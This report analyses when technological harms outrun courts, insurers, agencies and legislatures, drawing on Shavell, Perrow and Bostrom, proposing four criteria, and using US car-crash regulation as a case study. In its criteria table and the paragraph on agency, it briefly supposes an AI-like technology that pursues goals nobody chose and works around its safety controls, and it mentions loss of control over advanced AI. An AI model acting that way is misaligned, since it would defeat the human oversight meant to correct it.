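# When a Technology's Harms Outrun Ordinary Regulation: Criteria, Past Cases and AI

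## What do ordinary regulatory institutions need in order to work?

Most technologies injure some of the people who use them or live near them, and most societies reduce those injuries over time without giving the technology up. They do this mainly through five ordinary regulatory institutions: courts that award damages, insurers, safety agencies, the criminal law and normal legislation. These institutions act mostly on harm that has already happened, and there are some harms they cannot deal with. Knowing which harms these are, and why, helps a government decide when to go further, for example by restricting a technology because of damage that nobody has yet seen. Four features affect the answer: how fast the technology spreads, whether anyone can undo the damage, whether anyone can trace it to its source, and whether the technology itself can pursue goals. The question is older than artificial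 intelligence (AI), though AI has made it more pressing. It concerns particular harms rather than whole technologies, since courts may routinely handle some of the harms a technology causes but be unable to address others.

### A heater fire and the institutions that respond

Suppose an electric heater with a faulty thermostat overheats and burns down a house. The family escapes but loses all its belongings.

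The owner can sue the manufacturer for damages, meaning money to cover the loss. The claim falls under tort law, in which the victim, not the state, seeks a remedy for a wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* explains that the person suing must establish every element of the wrong. One element is causation, so the owner must show that the heater started the fire, and not the wiring or a candle. In most accident cases the victim must also show negligence, meaning that the injurer took less care than the courts require. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008) calls negligence the dominant rule. Under the alternative, strict liability, the injurer pays however careful he was, and courts use that rule mainly for especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives. According to a Lumen Learning course text, many American states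 also apply it to defective products, so a manufacturer is liable for the injuries they cause even if it inspected its output and took every possible precaution. The owner may therefore win by proving the defect and its link to the fire.

Justia's *The Costs and Benefits of Tort Liability* treats compensation, such as a payment to a family whose heater caught fire, as a transfer of wealth, and says the main benefit of tort law is the precautions that potential injurers take. Let *x* be what the heater's manufacturer spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of a fire, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm a fire does. Society is best off when the total *x* + *p(x)h* is as small as possible. A manufacturer that must pay *h* after every fire faces the same total, so it will improve the thermostat until a further dollar of care would save less than a dollar of expected harm, without an official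 having to tell it how.

Insurance also moves the cost of the fire away from the family, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Tort Law* describes it as an alternative to tort law for that purpose. The family's own insurer pays for the rebuilding and may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, which probably has liability insurance of its own. Whether that liability policy makes heaters safer depends on what the insurer can observe. Shavell's survey explains that if the insurer can see how carefully the factory works, it can set a premium equal to the expected harm, and the manufacturer earns back its spending on care through a lower premium. If the insurer cannot see this, full coverage would remove much of the manufacturer's reason to be careful, so coverage is usually partial. Fear of this effect delayed the sale of liability insurance for decades in many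 countries, and the Soviet Union did not allow it at all. Insurers also need a record of past losses to calculate premiums, and losses that do not all occur at once, and house fires meet both conditions.

A safety agency can act on every heater of the same type. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can set standards for household products and seek the recall of a model already in homes. A standard applies before the next fire and covers heaters that would never have burned anything. The agency still learns largely from fires, complaints and injury reports, and a recall works only if somebody can identify the model and get the heaters back. Inspectors also often arrive after an accident. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) points out that a fire, a crash or an oil spill gives regulators a reason to investigate,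 because the accident is a sign that someone may have broken the rules.

Criminal law applies, and the state brings the case, if an executive knew of the fault and hid it or if someone used the heater to burn the house down on purpose. *The Domain of Torts*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, defines accidents as interactions that neither side wanted and separates them from coercive ones, for which lawmakers replace compensation with harsh criminal penalties. Prison can deter an arsonist who owns nothing and so has no damages to fear, but not someone who expects never to be found or does not care about the punishment.

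If heaters keep causing house fires, the legislature can change the rules for everyone, for example by requiring smoke alarms in rented homes or widening the agency's powers. Much of the present system developed this way. CALI's *A 21st-Century Overview of Tort Law* describes how changes in tort law in the early twentieth century helped give rise to workers' compensation, private insurance and consumer protection law in the United States. Such legislation takes years, and a majority usually supports it only after many people have been harmed.

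Nearly all of these responses bring improvements only after a fire, so they depend on several conditions. Investigators must be able to identify the cause, or the court has no defendant, the agency no product to recall and the prosecutor no suspect. The defendant must be able to pay, or the prospect of damages loses much of its deterrent effect. Institutions also need time to learn, because an insurer needs years of claims and an agency needs enough incidents to tell a bad thermostat from a careless owner. The harm must be small enough for society to survive while they learn. Finally, the people who create the risk must respond to penalties such as a judgment, a higher premium or a prison sentence. A heater fire is an unremarkable case because it meets all of these conditions.

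### When liability is enough: Shavell's four determinants

Economists of law have asked when a society can rely on damages after an accident and when it should set safety rules beforehand. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) argues that the answer depends on four factors: the difference in knowledge between public authorities and private parties, the possibility that injurers cannot pay in full, the chance that they will never be sued, and administrative cost. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983), provides the mathematics and most of the everyday examples.

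Regulators need to know enough about the risks they regulate. When a man chops down a tree in his backyard, he can see how likely it is to hit his neighbour's garage, but an agency could know little about that. Liability leaves the decision with him. A regulator who cannot tell one risk from another has to set a single standard for all, which demands too much care from people who pose little danger and too little from those who pose a lot. Liability has less of an advantage over regulation where the right precaution is easy to establish, as with pasteurising milk, and regulation can have the advantage where judging the risk takes medical, epidemiological or ecological expertise. If firms underestimate a danger that the regulator understands, the threat of damages won't make them careful enough, because each firm weighs its precautions against the risk it believes in.

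**Ability to pay.** A hotel fire or dam collapse can cost more than the responsible firm owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) uses the term "judgment proof" for parties that cannot pay in full what they legally owe. Such a firm has no financial reason to prevent the part of the harm that exceeds its assets. A rule about exits or spillways depends less on the firm's wealth than liability does.

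People who cause harm can escape a lawsuit when the cause is hard to prove. A worker's lung cancer may come from his workplace, from medical X-rays or from nothing anyone did, and it may appear decades after the exposure. Even when the source is clear, the harm may be spread across so many people that no single victim finds it worthwhile to sue. In either case, the injurer expects to pay less than the harm he causes, so he takes less care. An inspector can measure the dust in a factory without having to prove whose cancer it caused.

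**Administrative cost** tends to favour liability over regulation, and Shavell's 2012 paper explains why with a hypothetical example. A restaurant faces a 4 percent long-term risk of a fire that would do $100,000 of harm. Sprinklers costing $2,000 would cut the risk to 1 percent, so they prevent $3,000 of expected harm and are worth installing. Checking whether a restaurant has them costs $500. If the fine for having no sprinklers is $100,000, inspectors can visit one restaurant in fifty at random and still make installation worthwhile, at an average cost of $10 per restaurant. Under the negligence rule, a court checks only after a fire. Restaurants install the sprinklers, so the risk of fire falls to 1 percent and the average cost of checking is $5. Liability is cheaper because an owner who skips the sprinklers becomes four times as likely to face a court inquiry, and that prospect deters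 him without the inquiry having to take place.

To isolate the effect, Shavell assumes that a court's inquiry costs no more than an inspector's visit, and the result depends on this assumption. If the inquiry cost ten times as much, the negligence rule would cost $50 per restaurant, which is less than inspecting every restaurant but more than random visits. For real litigation, Shavell's 2008 survey reports estimates of a dollar or more in legal and other costs for every dollar that reaches a victim. It concludes that liability would be a poor way to compensate people if it did not also prevent accidents.

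Whether liability or a regulatory standard works better depends on how much injurers own and how likely they are to be sued. In a numerical example from the 1983 model, injurers could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and the regulator cannot tell them apart. The best single standard would have each of them spend $86.12 on care. Liability alone works better than that standard when injurers own $80,000 and face a 90 percent chance of suit, and also when they own $70,000 and face a 65 percent chance. At $60,000 and 50 percent, the standard works better. Using both often works better than using either alone. In the first case, the regulator can then lower the standard to $70, since most injurers will exceed it for fear of being sued.

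Actual law resembles this arrangement. Safety rules usually set a minimum, and a firm that meets them can still be negligent. New York City's fire code requires a safe distance between open flames and decorations but does not appear to mention halogen lamps. A court could still hold a restaurant negligent for hanging paper streamers next to one. Shavell claims only that theory and practice match very approximately, and he includes pressure from interest groups among the reasons they differ.

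Shavell's model also assumes knowledge that a regulator may not have about a new technology. The regulator in the model does not know how dangerous any one party is, but does know how dangers are distributed across all parties and how much a given amount of care reduces the chance of an accident. In practice, that knowledge comes largely from experience. A heater standard, for example, is set after many fires. The model also measures success by adding the cost of care to the expected cost of accidents, and no accident in it is large enough to prevent further learning. The four determinants therefore explain how to divide work between courts and regulators when both have some information to act on, but not what to do about a harm that neither can handle.

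### What "outrun" means

A harm outruns an institution when the institution, working as designed, cannot reduce the harm before the damage becomes unacceptable. An institution can succeed without eliminating the harm. Heaters still cause fires, and nobody concludes that product law has failed. The definition involves a value judgment, because people disagree about how much damage is acceptable while an institution learns. People may tolerate a few dozen house fires while regulators develop a better thermostat standard, but very few would accept a few dozen dam failures while regulators learn how to make dams safer.

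The definition applies to one institution at a time. Cancer from workplace dust can outrun the courts because no victim can prove the source, but an agency can still prevent it by limiting the dust. A harm outruns ordinary regulation as a whole only when courts, insurers, agencies, prosecutors and legislatures cannot reduce it in time even by working together.

"Working as designed" excludes a large class of failures. An agency may have too few inspectors. The industry it oversees may have captured it, so that officials protect the firms rather than the public. A legislature may understand a danger and decline to act. If heaters keep burning houses for any of these reasons, the regulation is bad, but the harm has not outrun the institutions. The test is whether the fires would decline in time if the same agency had enough money, honest staff and the will to use its powers. If they would,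 the remedy is funding, reform or an election. There is a case for a different kind of intervention when even a well-funded, honest and willing agency could not reduce the fires in time.

It can be hard to tell whether a failure is limited to one institution or affects ordinary regulation as a whole. Justia's *The Efficiency of the Tort System as a Mechanism for Deterrence* describes companies that avoid researching the safety of their own products because the results could be used as evidence against them in court. This limits what courts can do, but a legislature could order the companies to run the tests and keep the records, so the limit applies only to courts.

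Either kind of misdiagnosis does harm. A government that mistakes capture for incapacity may create sweeping new powers and give them to the officials who were already serving the industry. If it instead mistakes incapacity for neglect, it may spend years enlarging an agency that could not have succeeded at any size, while the damage accumulates.

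## What tests have been proposed for when they fail?

Shavell's four determinants help a government choose between courts and regulators. Others have asked when neither will be enough, or when a technology needs rules of its own. A sociologist studied the design of dangerous machines, and a philosopher studied the spread of destructive power. Two government scientists looked at the number of people involved, and a group of legal and computing scholars looked at how legislatures word their rules. Each found a real difficulty, but none of their tests covers every way ordinary institutions can fail to control a harm.

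### Accidents without a culprit

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated after four small failures. Ohio University's *Book Review* of Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) traces the start to a leak of perhaps a cup of water from a seal, which probably caused a false signal that stopped two pumps. Emergency pumps started but pushed against valves that somebody had closed during maintenance two days earlier. A relief valve then stuck open, while a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and more than half of the core melted.

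Perrow writes in *Accidents, Normal*, a later summary of his theory, that the staff could easily have dealt with any one of these failures alone. He attributes the accident to two features of the plant. The first is interactive complexity, where failures in different parts can combine in ways that no designer or operator expected. The second is tight coupling, where trouble in one part spreads quickly to others and leaves little time or slack to correct it. A dam is tightly coupled, but people understand how it can fail. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a substitute can stand in for an absent teacher. A nuclear plant has both features, and Perrow concludes that it will occasionally have a serious accident however hard its staff try.

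In a pure case of this kind, nobody has done anything seriously wrong, so a court applying the negligence rule has no careless party to hold liable. Strict liability would still make the owner pay, but extra care by the operators would not prevent the next accident. Perrow therefore compares a system's potential for catastrophe with the cost of doing without it. Ohio University reports that he would abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restrict DNA research and some shipping, and tolerate and improve chemical plants, mining and road safety.

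The theory has been influential, but it may be too pessimistic about engineering. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that Perrow considers only one way to make a system safer, adding backup parts, which does increase complexity. Engineers can also simplify a system or loosen its coupling. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far apart, so that controllers have time to correct mistakes. A system that scores badly on Perrow's two features may therefore have a design that a safety agency could order a company to change.

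Perrow also concedes that the disasters at Bhopal, Chernobyl and the *Challenger* space shuttle were not the kind of accident his theory describes. In each case people made large, avoidable mistakes. The gas leak at Bhopal killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, so a harm can be enormous without any unexpected interaction between parts. The theory covers only accidents, so it leaves out the harm a technology does in normal use, such as warming from burning fossil fuels, and how easily someone could use a technology as a weapon.

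### Dangerous capabilities in many hands

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) centers on deliberate destruction. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long or removed the materials from every home. Most people would never have used the method, but in a large population a few would have, destroying one city after another.

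Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and no reliable mechanism solves global problems of cooperation. People's motives also vary widely, and criminal penalties do little to deter the few who would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

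Bostrom's test for this kind of vulnerability combines how easy an attack is with how much damage it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same five people could spend that year producing a germ that kills billions, one success would be enough to cause a catastrophe. He also describes vulnerabilities that don't depend on such attackers. Governments might have strong reasons to strike first in a nuclear crisis, millions of people might each add slightly to ruinous climate change, or an experiment might have a hidden and catastrophic side effect.

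Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. A technology that let a small group kill ten million people would not meet this threshold, even if no court or agency could control it. Bostrom sets the threshold this high because he wants to know what could justify drastic remedies, such as real-time worldwide surveillance. He leaves open whether his hypothesis is true.

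Kusnezov and Jones (2017), in *Are Some Technologies Beyond Regulatory Regimes?*, share the worry about wide access but try to express it as a formula. The authors, from the US Department of Energy and Sandia National Laboratories, mainly discuss cyberattacks and suggest that gene editing is similar. In their model many players choose repeatedly among many actions, and each keeps a running score *Q* for every action:

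new *Q* = (1 − α) × old *Q* + what the action would have earned this round

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the rate of forgetting. At α = 1, a player remembers only the last round. The probability of choosing an action is proportional to exp(β*Q*), where β measures how strongly players favour what has worked. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a high β they nearly always repeat the most successful action. With *p* players, behaviour settles only if α/β is at least about √*p*. Otherwise it is chaotic, and players keep changing their actions unpredictably.

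Suppose there are 10,000 hackers. The square root is 100, and since α cannot exceed 1, β must be about 0.01 or less. At 0.01, a hacker would choose one kind of attack only about 1 percent more often than another after seeing that it would have earned one unit more. Payoffs in the model typically differ by a unit or two. Real attackers repeat profitable attacks, so Kusnezov and Jones infer that cyberattacks lie deep in the chaotic region, and that behaviour would settle only if coercion or ethics made people nearly indifferent among their options. In their view, reaching a lasting treaty means finding a Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which no player can gain by changing course alone. They suggest that chaotic games may have no such equilibria for regulators to find by traditional means.

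This last step is mistaken. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random among their actions. The formula comes from *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016), which states that complicated games typically have many equilibria and that the difficulty lies in finding one. The paper shows that players who learn by trial and error may never settle on one. An authority can sometimes direct people to an outcome they would not have reached on their own, as when it tells everyone to drive on the same side of the road.

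The result also depends on assumptions that don't fit regulation well. Sanders and colleagues find chaos when the players' interests conflict, but when interests coincide, players with long memories settle on one of several stable outcomes. Their model draws the payoffs at random and holds them fixed, whereas laws work largely by changing payoffs. A fine makes an action less rewarding, and a security standard makes an attack less likely to succeed. Kusnezov and Jones allow regulation to work only by weakening the players' preference for actions with higher payoffs, which omits most of what a legislature can do.

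Driving is a useful check on the model. With a million drivers, β would have to be 0.001 or less, yet drivers do stick with what has worked for them, and governments still regulate driving. The chaotic case may not apply to drivers because they share an interest in avoiding crashes, but then the conflict of interests matters more than the number of players. Regulators also need only to reduce harm, which may be possible even if behaviour never settles. A bank, for example, can reduce its losses from fraud even if fraudsters keep inventing new methods.

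One observation still holds without the formula. When a dangerous tool becomes cheap and easy to use, many people can learn to misuse it faster than officials can revise the rules, and strict rules in one country may simply move the activity to another. Kusnezov and Jones end by suggesting that small, well-placed interventions might limit the instability, as physicists have done with chaotic systems, and any that worked would be a form of regulation.

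### Rules for a technology and rules for its effects

A legislature can forbid a result, whatever produced it, or it can regulate a particular technology. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, prefer the first approach, which they call technology-neutral, partly because companies can avoid a rule about one technology by switching to another. When European law restricted crops altered by recombinant DNA technology, seed producers turned to causing random mutations with chemicals and radiation, methods that may be just as risky. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further and argues that the larger danger is the response to a new technology, because a rush to govern it can sacrifice the durability and generality of older law on injuries, contracts and due process.

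Wang and colleagues accept a rule aimed at the technology itself if it meets three conditions:

- Neutral rules must be impractical. Damage from a nuclear meltdown is so severe and lasting that governments control access to nuclear material and prescribe how plants operate.
- The risk must be severe, plausible and due to the technology. Image generators can produce fake sexual pictures of real people instantly, cheaply and in huge numbers, so a law might require the generators to block them.
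- The benefits of the rule must exceed its harms. Some American states and cities have banned certain uses of facial recognition on the ground that the danger to privacy and the risk of wrongful arrest outweigh its usefulness.

These conditions are sensible guidance for writing a rule, but a technology-specific rule can still be an ordinary one, such as a consumer agency's heater standard. Meeting the three conditions therefore does not show that ordinary institutions have failed or that a government needs an extraordinary intervention. An extraordinary intervention is one that restricts people because of harm not yet seen, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The first condition also leaves the hardest question open, since someone still has to explain why neutral rules would not work.

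An earlier attempt to answer that question used scores. The Arms Control Association's *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies* reviews a 2012 book in which Jonathan Tucker and his contributors rated 14 biological and chemical technologies. They rated how governable each one was as high, medium or low, based on its maturity, the number of sciences it combined, whether it was mainly hardware or information, how fast it was advancing and how widely it had spread across countries. They scored the risk of misuse separately. Only miniature devices for making chemicals scored high on both, and viral genome synthesis was in the next group.

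The Arms Control Association review asks whether another team of equally good experts would have given the same scores. The categories could be hard to apply even for the book's contributors. According to Robert Hunt Sprinkle's review of *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security* (2013), one contributor objected to the division between hardware and information because DNA is both. Such scores will always involve judgment, but experts are more likely to agree if each level describes something that an institution can or cannot do.

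### Four criteria and the institutions they disable

Four criteria can be defined this way. A high score means more difficulty for the institutions, so a harm that is hard to trace scores high on attribution.

| Criterion | Low | Medium | High | What a high score disables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of diffusion | A legislature can act before most of the exposure occurs | Only an agency with existing powers can act in time | Neither can act in time | Legislatures and agencies |
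| Irreversibility | Money or repairs make good most of the loss | Some losses are permanent, but society recovers and somebody can withdraw the cause | Society could not recover, or nobody can withdraw the cause | Every remedy that comes after the harm |
| Attribution | Investigators usually find who or what caused the harm | They succeed only in some cases or at great expense | They can seldom link a particular harm to a particular person or firm | Courts and insurers |
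| Agency | The technology pursues no goals of its own | It chooses its own steps towards a goal that a person set and can supervise | It pursues goals or takes actions that nobody chose, and can work around controls | Rules addressed to human decisions |

Whether a technology spreads too fast for regulators depends on how quickly they can act. If a product takes five years to spread, a safety agency that can issue a standard in one year has time to respond, but a legislature that needs ten does not. Acting sooner doesn't fully solve this, because early on nobody may know what the harm will be, a problem known as Collingridge's dilemma.

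Irreversibility has a medium level because ordinary law can handle many permanent losses. A death in a house fire is permanent, but damages and product recalls still help prevent more deaths. Both remedies fail at the high level, because no firm could pay for the collapse of a society and no recall could retrieve a spreading germ or a file that thousands of people have copied.

Attribution matters to liability insurers as well as courts, because an insurer cannot match premiums to the harm each customer causes without knowing which customer caused it. An agency may manage without this knowledge if it can control the source of the harm in advance.

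Agency is different from the complexity that Perrow described. A reactor can behave in ways its operators do not expect, but it does not look for ways around its safety systems, as a technology with agency might. Negligence law, licensing and criminal penalties all rest on the assumption that a person makes the important choices and that the threat of a penalty can change them. That assumption would be weaker for a technology with high agency, although the law could still reach the choices of the people who built or released it.

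The speed criterion draws on Tucker's measures of technological advance and international spread, and on what Kusnezov and Jones say about cheap technologies with many users. The irreversibility criterion comes from Bostrom, who writes that "We can invent but we cannot un-invent", and from Wang and colleagues, who doubt that remedies after the fact are adequate for irreversible damage. The attribution criterion extends Shavell's point that injurers can escape a lawsuit. Wang and colleagues add a newer version, in which one company alters another's AI model and a court can no longer cleanly separate their contributions. None of these tests makes agency a separate criterion, though Wang and colleagues do count loss of control over advanced AI among the possible catastrophes. The three levels and the matching of criteria to institutions are this report's own synthesis.

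Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because a high score on one criterion means that some institutions can't deal with the harm but others still can. Cancer from workplace dust, for example, scores high on attribution, but inspectors can still act against the dust. Two high scores are more dangerous together when the second rules out the institution that would have made up for the first. If the dust came from a new product that reached every workplace before any agency could act, inspectors would be too late as well.

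Each harm is scored separately because one technology can cause several kinds. Police can usually identify the driver who hits a pedestrian, but nobody can say which cars' exhaust contributed to a child's asthma, so a single score for "the car" would be wrong about one of these harms. General-purpose AI makes the problem worse, as Wang and colleagues point out, because the same model may write a children's story, draft a legal document or produce code with a security flaw, and each use has its own risks and its own body of law. Perrow placed "DNA" on his chart as a single item, but a supplier that sends a laboratory the wrong sequence causes an ordinary commercial loss, while an attacker who builds a virus from correctly filled orders causes harm that no refund or lawsuit can repair.

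## Why did car crashes stay within the reach of ordinary regulation?

Cars have killed people in crashes, exposed them to lead and warmed the climate, and institutions have handled some of these harms much better than others. Crashes are a useful baseline because courts, insurers, police and legislatures have dealt with them for more than a century, and the records are good.

The American figures in the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* begin in 1913, when the country had about 1.3 million motor vehicles and 4,200 people died in crashes. By 2023 annual deaths had risen to 44,762, but there were 284.6 million vehicles, so deaths per 10,000 vehicles had fallen from 33.38 to 1.57. Deaths per mile, a better measure of risk, fell 93 percent, from 18.65 per 100 million miles in 1923, the first year with a mileage estimate, to 1.38 in 2023.

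The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for car safety, keeps a separate count that includes only deaths within 30 days of a crash on a public road. The Council uses figures from the National Center for Health Statistics. NHTSA's totals are lower, by about 3,700 for 2023. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) estimates 36,640 deaths in 2025 and a rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles, the second lowest on the agency's record after 1.08 in 2014.

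Not everyone has shared in the improvement. *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026), an analysis of the same federal data by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), shows that pedestrian deaths rose from 4,109 in 2009 to 7,080 in 2024.

### From careful drivers to safer cars

For half a century, Americans tried to make driving safer mainly by changing drivers and roads. Albaum (2005) recounts in *Safety Sells*, an IIHS-supported history of the airbag, that carmakers and motorists lobbied for national regulation in the 1900s, but Congress left the matter to the states. The states wrote traffic laws and introduced driving licences, which let officials test drivers and remove dangerous ones from the road.

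Courts and insurers dealt with the crashes that still happened. A victim could usually identify the other driver and sue. Massachusetts made liability insurance compulsory in 1927, so that fewer victims would face a driver who could not pay. Manufacturers also became easier to sue. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court held Buick liable to a man whose car collapsed because of a defective wheel, even though he had bought the car from a dealer and not directly from Buick.

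According to Albaum, most safety professionals believed that drivers caused almost every accident and that cars were already as safe as manufacturers could make them. Research in the 1950s undermined this view by showing that most deaths and serious injuries occurred because the crash threw people against the inside of the car or out of it. The cause of an injury was therefore partly separate from the cause of the crash, and a better-designed car could save even a careless driver.

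Congress unanimously passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966. The act created the agency that became NHTSA and empowered it to set safety standards for all new vehicles, including standards that would force manufacturers to develop equipment they otherwise would not have. Early standards covered seat belts, stronger door locks and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash.

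*Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, a study for NHTSA (Kahane, 2015), estimates that these technologies saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts account for 329,715 of them, but for years most people did not wear the belts in their cars. In 1984, New York passed the first state law requiring drivers to wear them, and other states followed. Belts saved 1,151 lives in 1984 and 6,190 in 1989.

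Roads improved too. Interstate highways, where the death rate per mile is half that of other main roads, carried 3.7 percent of traffic in 1960 and 24.3 percent in 2010. Drunk driving declined, ambulances arrived sooner and surgeons saved more of the injured.

### Twenty-nine years to an airbag

Airbags appealed to regulators because few people wore seat belts, and an airbag protects people without their having to do anything. In July 1969 the agency announced it was considering a rule on automatic protection, and it expected manufacturers to respond with airbags for everyone in the front seats. It issued a rule in 1971, but the manufacturers objected to the cost and fought it in the courts and through the White House.

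In 1972 a federal court struck down most of the rule because the crash test was not objective enough. The court still let manufacturers use another device the rule allowed, an ignition interlock that stopped a car from starting until its occupants had buckled up. Manufacturers put interlocks in their 1974 models, and furious motorists complained to Congress. Safety advocates estimated that interlocks might save 10,000 lives a year, but Congress prohibited the agency from requiring them or any belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds.

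The Reagan administration cancelled the requirement for automatic protection in 1981, but the Supreme Court ruled two years later that it had not justified the decision. In 1984 Elizabeth Dole, the transportation secretary, brought the requirement back. She promised to withdraw it if states with two-thirds of the population passed seat-belt laws, according to the trade publication Automotive Fleet. This gave manufacturers a reason to lobby for those laws.

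The requirement allowed automatic belts as well as airbags, but Albaum explains that buyers thought airbags were safer. Chrysler began to advertise airbags, and the industry's opposition weakened. In 1991 Congress passed a law requiring airbags in all new cars and light trucks from September 1, 1998, more than 29 years after the first notice.

Airbags also killed people, 242 in total according to Automotive Fleet, many of them children or small women. Deaths peaked at 53 in 1997. Investigators could trace them to the force of the bag, so manufacturers redesigned it and safety groups urged parents to put children in the back seat. The danger was new, but the usual process of finding and correcting a fault worked.

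There is no sound estimate of how many people died because of the long delay. *Airbags Have Saved Tens of Thousands of Americans*, from the advocacy group Center for Effective Government, claims that the industry's obstruction led to three times as many deaths as airbags had prevented. Any such figure depends on guesses about how well early airbags would have worked and how many people would have worn belts. Forecasts from the period are a poor substitute. Around 1981, analysts commonly expected automatic restraints to save 6,000 to 12,000 lives a year, but Kahane estimates that frontal airbags saved 3,423 in 2007, their best year. *Validating Benefit and Cost Estimates* (Thompson, Segui-Gomez and Graham, 2002) found that the 1984 model for predicting airbags' benefits no longer held when values from 1997 were entered.

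Frontal airbags saved about 3,000 people a year between 2004 and 2012, when most cars had them. By a rough calculation, they would have saved about 30,000 more people if they had spread through the fleet ten years earlier and worked equally well. The true figure could be much lower, because early airbags might have killed more children, or much higher, because they would have protected a population that seldom wore belts. The fight over airbags also helped produce the belt laws, and by 2012 belts were saving about five times as many people as frontal airbags.

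### How much credit does regulation deserve?

The 1966 Act did not work as Congress had planned. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (Mashaw and Harfst, 2017) argues that judges pushed the agency away from setting standards and towards ordering recalls. Courts heard ten cases about the agency's rules between 1968 and 1978, and the agency lost six. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a required technology was practicable, which the agency could hardly supply for equipment that was not yet in use. It did much better with recalls, where it had to show only that a safety-related part had failed in more than a trivial number of vehicles. It did not need to explain the failures or prove that anyone had been hurt.

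By the mid-1980s the agency had largely given up making major rules, although the legal scholar Cary Coglianese disputes that it retreated. Mashaw and Harfst report that in recent years it has recalled more vehicles than Americans bought new. Recalls can address only a small share of crashes, because vehicle failure accounted for 2.4 percent of those in a federal survey, and some of those failures came from age or poor maintenance. When rulemaking revived around 2000, the new rules mostly required equipment that manufacturers were already installing. Rear-view cameras, for example, were standard or optional on 85 percent of vehicles by the time the agency required them in 2014.

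Although Congress had given an agency the power to act before people were hurt, the courts pushed it back towards acting afterwards. This was harmful but tolerable for car crashes, because each year's deaths provided more evidence for the next rule or lawsuit. It would be a more serious weakness for a harm that society could not accept even once.

Mashaw and Harfst also claim that nearly 75 percent of the fall in the risk of driving would have happened without the agency's standards. They base this on Kahane's study, which estimates how many people would have died if cars had none of the safety equipment introduced since the mid-1950s. Kahane combines the measured effect of each device. Suppose 1,000 unbelted drivers die in a certain type of frontal crash in cars with 1960 technology. Energy-absorbing steering columns reduce these deaths by 12.1 percent, leaving 879. Lap-and-shoulder belts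 reduce the remainder by 42 percent, leaving 510. Kahane runs this calculation backwards, starting from the actual deaths and adding the people whom the equipment saved.

In 1966, 4.57 occupants of cars and light trucks died per 100 million miles. By 2012 the rate had fallen by 3.75, to 0.82. Kahane estimates that without the safety equipment it would have fallen by 2.75, from 4.61 to 1.86. That is 73 percent of the actual fall, which is where the "nearly 75 percent" comes from.

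Kahane instead concludes from the same numbers that equipment and everything else contributed almost equally. Between 1960 and 2012, equipment cut the risk to 44 percent of what it would have been, and everything else cut it to 43 percent. Multiplying the two gives about 19 percent, which matches the actual fall of 81 percent. Mashaw and Harfst's method can also be reversed by assuming that only equipment improved after 1966. The rate would then have dropped to about 2.03, a fall 68 percent as large as the actual one. This 68 percent and their original 73 percent add up to far more than 100, so neither can be a share of the credit.

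Government was also responsible for part of "everything else", including new highways, lower speed limits and laws against drunk driving. Other parts would have happened without it, such as the baby boomers growing out of their most dangerous driving years. Kahane's estimate for equipment, meanwhile, includes belts that people wore because state law required it, and devices that manufacturers installed before any standard required them. Mashaw and Harfst suggest that buyers and lawsuits would have spread many of these devices anyway, because a manufacturer that leaves out a safety feature its competitors offer may lose in court when someone is hurt.

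The evidence that federal standards made driving safer is therefore limited. There is much better evidence that ordinary institutions together made it safer, helped somewhat by demographic change.

Those institutions could have done better. Leonard Evans, a traffic safety researcher, argues on his website Science Serving Society that the United States had the world's safest traffic until the mid-1960s and then fell behind other countries. He blames a policy built around the airbag. Even if he is right, the other countries succeeded with ordinary laws. The Australian state of Victoria required people to wear seat belts in 1970, fourteen years before New York did. The United States used the available tools poorly, but those tools could still reduce crashes.

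### Crashes, lead and carbon dioxide

Crashes score low on three of the four criteria and medium on irreversibility. The two other harms from the same machine score higher.

| Criterion | Crashes | Lead from petrol | Carbon dioxide from exhaust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of diffusion | Low | Low | Low |
| Irreversibility | Medium | Medium | High |
| Attribution | Low | High | High |
| Agency | Low | Low | Low |

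Cars spread slowly enough for legislatures to keep up. Albaum notes that 79 percent of American families owned one by 1965, more than fifty years after states began writing traffic laws, and people drove about four times as many miles in 2012 as in 1960. A death in a crash is permanent, but each crash harms only a few people, and others can then change the car, the road or the law. A crash also leaves wreckage, witnesses and usually a driver whom police can identify. Drivers fear injury, higher premiums and prison, so penalties and incentives can work.

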